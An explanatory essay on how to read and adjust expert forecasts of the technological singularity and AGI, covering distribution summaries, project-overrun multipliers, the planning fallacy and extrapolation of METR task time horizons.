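# When might a technological singularity occur? The case for skepticism and for multiplying expert timelines

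## What is being forecast, and what a multiplier does to the forecast

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, usually driven by AI that improves AI, changes faster than people can predict or steer. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have given dates for it, or for milestones they expect to come before it, ranging from 2027 to well into the next century. Many readers do not take these forecasts at face value. Some borrow a rule of thumb from project planning and double or triple the number of years remaining until the expert's best estimate. Others expect a wait of more than a hundred years. Whether either approach makes sense depends on which event the expert was forecasting, which date the reader took from the forecast, and why the reader thinks the date should be later.

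### Three ideas of a singularity

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

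The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was most concerned with how a singularity would affect prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought that progress driven by minds greater than ours would be too fast and too strange to foresee. He described four routes to such minds: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, a period that is nearly over.

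In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological change speeds up exponentially and will eventually be fast enough to transform human life irreversibly, as people merge with their machines. He dates this singularity to 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the arithmetic. By his forecast, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new hardware will perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second, roughly his figure for all living human brains together. Kurzweil places the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars alone will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's new hardware will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He gave the same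 threshold, a billionfold growth in intelligence, in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*. AI Impacts object that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion. A threshold of one would bring the singularity forward by more than a decade. Kurzweil separately forecasts human-level AI for 2029.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts nine overlapping theories of the singularity, though the three it singles out as most consequential are close to Good's explosion, Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's merger. With so many versions in use, nobody can score a forecast of "the singularity" as it stands. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". As Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the term has no agreed measurable threshold, so Altman could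 be right by Good's standard and wrong by Kurzweil's.

### The milestones that forecasters date

Forecasters therefore mostly predict the arrival of something narrower. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about the full automation of labour. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median answers in the latest large survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years, although the two definitions look nearly alike.

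Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most popular milestone to forecast, and its definition is the least settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI with very good professionals and excludes physical work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, compares it with the best human experts. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027.

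| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out every occupation |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
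| AGI (AI Futures Project) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

HLMI requires a robot that can fix a boiler in an unfamiliar cellar, but neither kind of AGI does. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 and someone who expects HLMI in 2060 may therefore disagree only about robots. Forecasters separately estimate the time between AGI and superintelligence, which they call the takeoff. Good reasons for doubling the time until AGI do not by themselves justify doubling the takeoff, because AI systems rather than people might carry out most of it.

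AI is already fairly far along toward these milestones. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made their coding about four times as fast. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, allowing for some exaggeration, put the figure at two. By autumn, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Human researchers still direct the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

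### A forecast is a spread of years

Few serious forecasters believe in a single year. They spread their probability over many, and the date that reaches a headline is one summary of that spread. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster considers just six possible arrival years for some milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| 2034 | 10% | 40% |
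| 2036 | 20% | 60% |
| 2046 | 20% | 80% |
| 2066 | 10% | 90% |
| 2126 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the most likely single year, is 2030. The median, the year by which the running total of probability passes 50%, is 2036. The mean is 2048, because multiplying each wait by its probability and adding the results gives 22 years. The 10th and 90th percentiles, the years by which the running total passes 10% and 90%, are 2030 and 2066. A forecaster asked "when?" could truthfully give any of these years, which span 36 years.

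Forecasts like this one typically have a mode earlier than the median and a median earlier than the mean. The event can't happen before today but could happen arbitrarily late, so the distribution has a long right tail that raises the mean and barely changes the median. Pooled answers from many people are skewed in the same way. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports polls from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave the year by which they saw an even chance of HLMI. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few chose very late ones. These figures reflect disagreement between experts and don't show how uncertain any one expert was about the date.

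Comparing different summaries of a forecast can exaggerate how much it has changed. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replies that the articles compared an old mode with new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but part of the reported delay was only the difference between a mode and a median.

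Some medians are also conditional. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel dates AGI to 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures all assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Together, they imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only some years later, perhaps around 2057, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions. Anyone who wants to move the panel's date later should first make this correction, which relies only on the panel's own figures.

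### The multiplier

A multiplier, written *k*, scales the remaining time:

adjusted date = today + *k* × (forecast date − today)

A forecast made in 2026 that names 2036 implies a wait of ten years. Multiplying that wait by *k* = 3 gives thirty years and an adjusted date of 2056. With *k* = 1 the date stays at 2036, and with *k* = 0.5 it becomes 2031. Once the milestone has arrived, the realised multiplier can be calculated by dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait. If the milestone arrives in 2046, the actual wait is twenty years and the realised multiplier is 2.

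"Today" in the formula means the day of the forecast, which is easy to forget. Vinge, who first wrote "within thirty years", noted a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for thirty years, and added calendar dates to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity". Multiplication makes the ambiguity larger. A forecast from 2016 that names 2036 becomes 2076 if a reader triples the wait from 2016, but 2056 if the reader starts the count in 2026. The date also moves if a reader keeps re-applying the rule. If the expert still says 2036 in 2030, tripling the remaining wait gives 2048. With a fixed multiplier of three, each year that passes without a change in the forecast brings the tripled date two years closer, until it meets the expert's date.

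A multiplier delays distant forecasts more than near ones. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Taking the end of that year as the date, and counting from the end of 2026, tripling the wait gives the end of 2029. The two-year delay is a mild caution. Tripling the wait until the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 gives 2098, which is close to a prediction of "not in my lifetime."

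Which summary the reader multiplies matters just as much. In the six-year example, *k* = 3 turns the mode into 2038, the median into 2056 and the mean into 2092. The forecaster already gave an 80% chance of arrival by 2056, so a reader who treats that year as the new even-odds date thinks the forecaster's whole distribution is too early. If the reader only wants a date by which arrival is likely, the forecast can stay unchanged.

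### Two reasons to multiply

Those two readers need different evidence. The one who moves the median is using the multiplier to correct a bias, because similar forecasts have erred in one direction. That correction needs a record of realised multipliers for forecasts that really are similar. The other reader is adding a safety margin, a shift away from the best estimate because mistakes in one direction do more harm. A margin can make sense even when the forecaster is unbiased. The case for it depends on the width of the spread and on what is at stake, and the forecaster's past failures matter only if they show that the spread was too narrow.

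A bias correction can shorten a forecast as well as lengthen it. Kurzweil argued that experts underestimate long-run progress because they assume today's pace will continue. When a Nobel laureate said self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of work at the current rate. But he said the rate doubles every decade, so the work would take twenty-five calendar years, which is a multiplier of 0.25. Smooth doubling every ten years gives closer to thirty years, or 0.3. The argument depends on the claim about doubling, and Kurzweil's anecdote is not a track record.

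The AI Futures Project has a short track record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the project's scenario. At that pace everything takes 1/0.65 times as long, a multiplier of about 1.5, which would move the scenario's 2027 takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% and lowered the multiplier to 1.3. If METR's autumn estimate is right, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. On that measure the multiplier would be below 1, nine months after a year of data had put it at about 1.5.

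Some forecasters also correct for a suspected bias in who makes forecasts. In 2021 Eli Lifland's median for AGI was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 the next year, after AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and by January 2026 it was 2035. His suspicion may well have been fair, but he could not use it to work out how large the correction should be. In August 2026 Lifland was still adding time to the forecast from his group's model to allow for flaws that nobody had found yet, so a reader who doubles the time to the published date for the same reason counts those flaws twice.

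The direction of a safety margin depends on who is deciding. The AI Futures Project holds that people should prepare for AGI to come soon because it might, whatever the best estimate is, which is a margin on the early side. Someone wondering whether to stop paying into a pension needs a margin on the late side, because the costly mistake is to count on a transformed economy that turns up late. In the six-year example, a ministry that wants rules in place before the milestone could sensibly aim for 2030, a multiplier of 0.4 on the median wait, while the saver could use the same forecast and sensibly plan for 2066, a multiplier of 4.

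The two reasons can also conflict in a single decision. Suppose the ministry finds good evidence that forecasts like this one take 50% longer than predicted to come true. It multiplies every wait by 1.5, which moves the median from 2036 to 2041 and the earliest year from 2030 to 2032. The ministry now believes the milestone is further off than the forecaster said, but it should still have its rules ready by 2032, four years before the forecaster's best estimate.

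## Project overruns as a reason to multiply, and whether they apply to AI

The habit of doubling or tripling forecasts comes from ordinary work. Builders, programmers and students finish late so often that people who depend on them learn to add time to their estimates, and some of those people treat AI forecasts the same way. Studies of project delays do support a multiplier, though in most cases one well below three. Most of the figures come from people predicting when they would finish their own projects. Some AI forecasts are also of this kind, but others extrapolate a trend, which can go wrong in a different way.

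### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They noticed that scientists and writers kept underestimating how long a project would take, even after long experience of missing their own deadlines. They argued that planners focus on the details of the current project, such as the chapters still to write, and neglect how similar projects turned out. Delays mostly come from events the plan leaves out, such as an illness or a broken machine. Each is unlikely, but there are many of them. A long plan is fragile even without surprises. If ten steps each have an independent 90% chance of going to schedule, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

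Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the idea in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis to predict when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 34 days but took 55, a multiplier of 1.6. Only about 30% finished by the date they had given. Even their forecasts of how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged 49 days, about a week too short.

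Two of their other experiments matter for AI. In one, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish. They spent most of the time on how the work would go and hardly mentioned earlier projects. When the experimenters made students connect their past experience to the task in front of them, the optimism disappeared. In another, observers predicted when someone else would finish, and they expected the work to take longer than it did. People have this optimistic bias when they plan their own work. It is therefore a better reason to distrust a company head's prediction of when the company will build AGI than to distrust the same prediction from an outside forecaster.

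### How late projects run

The most famous overrun in this literature is Kahneman's own, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1970s he persuaded Israel's education ministry that schools needed a curriculum on judgement and decision making, and he assembled a team to write it. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long they still needed, with answers from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long comparable teams had taken. Fox, whose own estimate had been in that range, replied that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

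That is a multiplier of four, the largest for a single project in this section. But Kahneman tells the story because the overrun was so large, which makes it weak evidence about the typical overrun. Fox's answer is more useful because it was based on a group of similar projects, was available on the day of the forecast, and was nearly right.

Ordinary software projects are the closest everyday comparison to AI development, and for decades the best-known figure for their overruns was far too high. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported an average schedule overrun of 222%, but this average left out every project that had finished on time and on budget. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared the available surveys and found typical overruns of 30 to 40%, with 60 to 80% of projects running over. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier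 Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) studied 1,471 computing projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six cost about three times its budget and took almost 70% longer than planned.

Flyvbjerg has spent much of his career collecting such records for large projects. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), which he wrote with Atif Ansar and colleagues, examined 245 large dams. Eight in ten were late, and construction took 44% longer than planned on average. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects and shows that overruns vary widely by type of project. Nuclear power stations went over budget by 120% on average and solar farms by 1%. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders have done nearly every step many times before.

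| Projects | Realised multiplier for time | A 2036 forecast made in 2026 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical software projects | 1.3 to 1.4 | 2039 to 2040 |
| Large dams | 1.4 | 2040 |
| Honours theses | 1.6 | 2042 |
| Worst sixth of computing projects | 1.7 | 2043 |
| Kahneman's curriculum | 4 | 2066 |

The software row mixes effort with calendar time because many surveys report only effort. All the rows also leave out unfinished projects. No multiplier could have captured the whole risk for a curriculum team with a 40% chance of never finishing. The same is true of AI forecasts if there is a real chance that the milestone never arrives.

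### From a reference class to a multiplier

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to be used for predicting it. To get a multiplier from one, a planner first collects finished projects of the same kind, together with the forecasts people made at the start. Dividing each actual duration by its forecast gives a list of realised multipliers. Suppose there are nine of them:

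0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, **1.3**, 1.5, 1.7, 2.2, 4.0

The middle value is 1.3, so correcting for bias turns a new ten-year forecast into thirteen years, with about an even chance of finishing by then. A planner who must not be late might multiply by 2.2 instead, because eight of the nine projects finished within 2.2 times their planned duration. That gives twenty-two years, and the extra nine are a safety margin. One project took four times as long as planned, and a planner who remembers only that project will multiply by four. It is also the main reason the mean of the list is as high as 1.7.

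The UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias, a supplement to its manual for appraising public spending, gives percentages to add to the forecast duration and cost of public projects. They come from a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. Planners start by adding 4% to the duration of a standard building project and 39% to that of a non-standard one. The largest addition for time, 54%, applies to equipment and development projects, the category closest to AI. Planners can reduce this to a minimum of 10% by showing that they have dealt with the known causes of delay. A ten-year forecast therefore starts at 15.4 years and may fall to 11. Development projects also start with a 200% addition for cost, which triples their forecast cost but not their forecast duration.

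Britain's Department for Transport went further in 2004 and let the uplift depend on how much risk a planner would accept. The guidance that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote for it adds 40% to a railway's estimated cost if an even chance of overrun is acceptable, and 57% if the chance must be no more than one in five. The 40% is purely a correction for bias, while the extra 17 points are a margin against overrun that a planner can calculate only by knowing how widely past overruns varied.

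Applying this to human-level AI is hard because no one has finished such a project. Using the Treasury's 54% would move 2036 to 2041, but that figure covers only the works themselves, after a client has decided what to build and found someone to build it. AGI has no settled specification. Someone who thinks this makes AI more prone to delay than any project on the list has a reason to expect a longer wait, but no measured multiplier to apply.

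### Hofstadter's law

Many people justify a larger factor by citing Hofstadter's law, the claim that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and used an AI forecast as his example. In the early days of computer chess, people estimated that a program would be world champion in ten years, but ten years later that still seemed more than ten years away. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about forty years after the first ten-year forecasts in the late 1950s.

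Taken literally, the law can't supply a multiplier. Someone who adds 50% to allow for it must then add another 50%, because the new date is also too early, and the factor grows from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.4 without end. It works better as a warning that people underestimate even the correction they need. Forecasters can also overestimate the difficulty of what remains, as Hofstadter did with chess. He was right that the early forecasters had been too hopeful, but he guessed in the same book that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Deep Blue could do little except play chess.

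### Adding or multiplying

Habryka's *AI Timelines* records a three-hour written debate from November 2023 in which three forecasters argued over whether Hofstadter's law applies to AI. At the time, Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil at Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would take before AI systems could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra thirteen and Erdil forty.

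Each wait is about three times the one before, but neither Cotra nor Erdil arrived at a forecast by tripling the previous one. Cotra started from the same kind of model as Kokotajlo, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI needs and when that much will be available, but she expected AI to need larger models and more tinkering. Erdil gave that kind of model an even chance of capturing most of what matters. He said his forecast would have been close to Cotra's if he had fully believed it. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He gave a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175.

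Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for Hofstadter's law, and Erdil thought the same about Cotra's. Kokotajlo suggested that the others applied the law by multiplying the whole wait, whereas he treated it as something like "add three years." Erdil agreed, saying he would lengthen a forecast about anything by multiplying. He thought adding a fixed number of years was a poor method unless there was a strong field-specific reason for it.

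Kokotajlo considered Hofstadter's law another name for the planning fallacy, which affects people who imagine carrying out a series of steps. He did not think it affected people who extend a trend. Nobody looks at decades of steady growth in computing power, he argued, and halves the slope of the line from today onwards because things take longer than expected, since the slope already includes past delays.

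Kokotajlo's own forecast combined the two methods. He could easily picture the milestone arriving in 2025. Because that scenario consisted of imagined steps, he doubled the wait from two years to four and got 2027. His later scenarios relied more on trends, so he did not lengthen them. He was open to the argument that he should add a few more years, but found it very implausible that he should add fifteen.

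He also admitted committing the fallacy himself. For three years he had assumed that if a fast route to AGI existed, at least one company would take it eagerly, but the companies had been slower than that. He counted this as a delay of a few years, because tedious engineering and hesitant managers don't double the amount of computing AGI requires.

Cotra had another argument for later dates that doesn't depend on bias. When the question is whether something will happen within four years, almost any doubt about the details raises the chance that it will take longer, because there is little room for it to happen sooner. She thought this applied less to twenty years, because many more big changes in society have taken twenty years than four. This is a reason to give very early dates less probability, but it doesn't justify multiplying every forecast by the same number. Doubts about a distant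 date can also make an earlier one more likely, because unknowns could speed AI up.

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil reassessed their forecasts in comments around the start of 2025. Cotra's timeline had become much shorter. In late 2023 she had helped fund tests made of tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI to master them in two to three years. AI now looked likely to do so in one to one and a half, a realised multiplier of about 0.5. But she had also expected a product that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, and the coding came first. Kokotajlo still forecast 2027. Erdil had shortened his forecast from forty years to thirty, mainly because AI companies' revenue and AI's mathematical ability had grown faster than he expected. In the debate he had suggested that AI might win gold at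 the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it reached that standard in under two.

These results fit Kokotajlo's distinction fairly well. Test scores rose along a curve and came early, but a useful product, which depended on many people completing many steps, came late. His own 2025 scenario was also a series of steps, and it was too early. Three years after the debate, AI still can't replace 99% of remote jobs, so the realised multiplier for that scenario is already at least 1.5. His doubled date may still prove right. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

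### What an error does to an extrapolated trend

Forecasters now most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent usually works several times faster.

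*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

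If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any longer horizon is

time left = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. To reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, the 27-hour horizon would have to grow 74-fold, which is 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take about 22 months, so the horizon would reach a working year in the autumn of 2028. This example illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict when the singularity will occur, because nobody has defined the singularity as a 2,000-hour task.

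Under this formula, if the true target is ten times higher, the horizon needs another 3.3 doublings, which add 12 months however long the original wait was. An error in the present level also changes the wait by a fixed amount. But if the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles.

| Assumption changed | Wait | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 months | 1 |
| Target is 20,000 hours | 34 months | 1.5 |
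| Present level is 33 times lower | 41 months | 1.8 |
| Doubling time is 7.2 months | 45 months | 2 |
| Target is 20,000 hours and doubling time is 7.2 months | 69 months | 3.1 |

Adding time, as Kokotajlo does, therefore suits someone who doubts the trend line's starting point or target, while multiplying, as Erdil does, suits someone who doubts its slope. Tripling the wait without changing the slope would require either raising the target to about 11 million hours (5,500 working years) or lowering the estimated horizon of today's best models to 18 seconds.

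So far, METR's time horizon has grown faster than its trend predicted. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. At one doubling every seven months, it should have taken 33 months to reach 27 hours, but it took 20, a realised multiplier of 0.6. Tripling the forecast would have put 27-hour horizons in 2033. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between, but the error would have to be very large for progress to have been slower than forecast.

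Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative, but November's 27 hours is close to her median. Extending the trend with a small adjustment for recent speed worked well here, and applying a multiplier above 1 to the timeline would have made the forecast worse.

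The slope could still change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early-2026 revision, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived by November. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the 22 months become 29, and if each takes 10% less time, they become 17. METR fits a constant doubling time because it matches the record best, but notes that a curve that later flattens would look the same early on.

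The time-horizon measure is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the earlier growth easier, but it doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because leading models had passed that range by 2025. Above it, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, as the formula requires. Nobody knows whether that still holds at 2,000 hours. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are already estimates rather than measurements.

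### From test tasks to real work

A stronger objection is that the line is based on tasks unlike most jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers a computer can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, goals no program can score, and knowledge a newcomer lacks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and train on them.

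Data from inside the companies now give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of at most about three hours on this work, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. At the current pace, closing that gap would take 11 months.

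Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap when AI must complete tasks 80% of the time, a stricter standard. He calculates that horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times those reported inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. As the table shows, a 33-fold error in the present level adds only 18 months to the wait. Slower growth would matter more, and Naam says OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer and the whole wait has to be multiplied. Four months of data from one company are too few to say by how much.

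For some work there is hardly a trend to extend. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the results good enough. The best model was rated borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. That is progress, but two ratings on a four-word scale aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Anyone forecasting when AI will have good research judgement must therefore rely at least partly on imagining how it will happen, which makes the forecast prone to the planning fallacy again.

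The same is true of forecasts that go beyond the automation of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. The extrapolation starts from a measured acceleration, but it assumes the compounding, which depends on what AI researchers will do once they exist. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their model of how automation feeds back into progress gave February 2027 when they fitted it to the latest estimate of the acceleration. The earliest date came from the method with the most assumptions about what happens next, so someone worried about the planning fallacy has more reason to lengthen that forecast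 than the others.

A reader can apply a multiplier to only the part of a forecast that is a project plan. Suppose a company's head of research expects the horizon to reach 2,000 hours in 22 months and then allows 12 months to turn such a system into a working replacement for the research staff. The 22 months come from extending a trend, while the 12 months are a plan for the company's own project. If the project overruns by a factor of 1.6, as the student theses did, the 12 months become 19 and the total rises from 34 months to 41, an overall multiplier of 1.2. For the total to triple with the 22 months unchanged, the project would have to take almost seven years.

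## From a best estimate to a date to plan for

A reader may have good reason to plan for a later date than the expert's, even if the expert has made no mistake. The expert may have given the most likely year, which usually comes well before the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. The reader may also lose more if the milestone comes late than if it comes early. Both effects depend on how widely the expert's probability is spread over the years, and a worked example shows how large a multiplier each can justify.

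### Why waits are skewed

A wait can't be shorter than zero, but it can last for centuries. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) contrasts two construction projects. The T-REX transport project in Denver finished 22 months early, an excellent result for a project expected to take about seven years. Builders began Barcelona's Sagrada Família in 1883, had completed 15% of it by 1926, and in 2013 expected to finish in 2026. Long delays also expose a project to new ones. If the church had been finished on time, the Spanish Civil War could not have delayed it.

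Uncertainty about speed has a similar effect. Suppose the work remaining before some AI milestone would take ten years at the expected pace. If research goes twice as fast, the milestone arrives five years early, but if research goes half as fast, it arrives ten years late.

When many such factors multiply together, the wait tends towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues (2023), in *Activity delay patterns in project networks*, studied 180 construction schedules and found that delays were lognormal after allowing for known risk factors. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, uses the same curve for the ratio of actual to estimated time in software. In the data he examined, the median ratio was 1, so a typical estimate was right, but the mean was 1.81 because a few tasks ran far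 over. He found more extreme overruns than a single lognormal curve allows, and suggested loosely that some tasks are essentially impossible. No comparable data exist for human-level AI, so the lognormal forecast in the rest of this section is only an illustration.

### One forecast, several dates

Let *t* be the wait in years, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm. The probability density is

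f(t) = 1/(tσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln t − μ)² / 2σ²)

The mode is where this curve peaks. Setting the derivative of ln f(t) to zero gives ln t = μ − σ², so the mode is e^(μ − σ²). Half of a bell curve lies below its centre, so the median is e^μ. The long right tail raises the mean to e^(μ + σ²/2). 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so the 90th percentile is e^(μ + 1.28σ).

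Suppose an expert considers ten years the most likely wait, with σ = 1. Then μ = ln 10 + 1, and the other summaries follow:

| Summary | Calculation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 10 | 10 years |
| Median | 10 × e | 27 years |
| Mean | 10 × e^1.5 | 45 years |
| 90th percentile | 10 × e^2.28 | 98 years |

The expert gives the milestone only a 16% chance of arriving within the "most likely" ten years. Multiplying the ten years by 2.7 converts the forecast's mode into its median, without correcting the forecast itself. The conversion factor is e^(σ²), which equals 2 when σ is 0.83 and 3 when σ is 1.05, so doubling or tripling a most likely wait can be exactly right. Tripling a *median* wait is a much stronger step. With σ = 1, the expert already gave the milestone an 86% chance of arriving by the resulting year.

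The effect appears in real forecasts. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches the best human experts in nearly all mental work. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. Ord was writing in March 2026, so the most likely wait was about two years and the median wait about four. A sceptic who doubled the most likely wait would have arrived at about Kokotajlo's own median.

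When an expert gives a date, it is often unclear whether they mean the median, the most likely date or something else. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software developers predicted how long a programming task would take and then explained what they meant by the number. Of the developers, 37% meant the time needed if nothing unexpected went wrong, 27% meant the most likely time, 9% meant a time that would very probably be enough, and only 5% meant the median. The other 22% didn't know. An AI company head who says "five years" in an interview might mean any of these. Surveys are usually clearer. Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the year by which they put the odds at 50%, so the median answer of 2040 needs no conversion.

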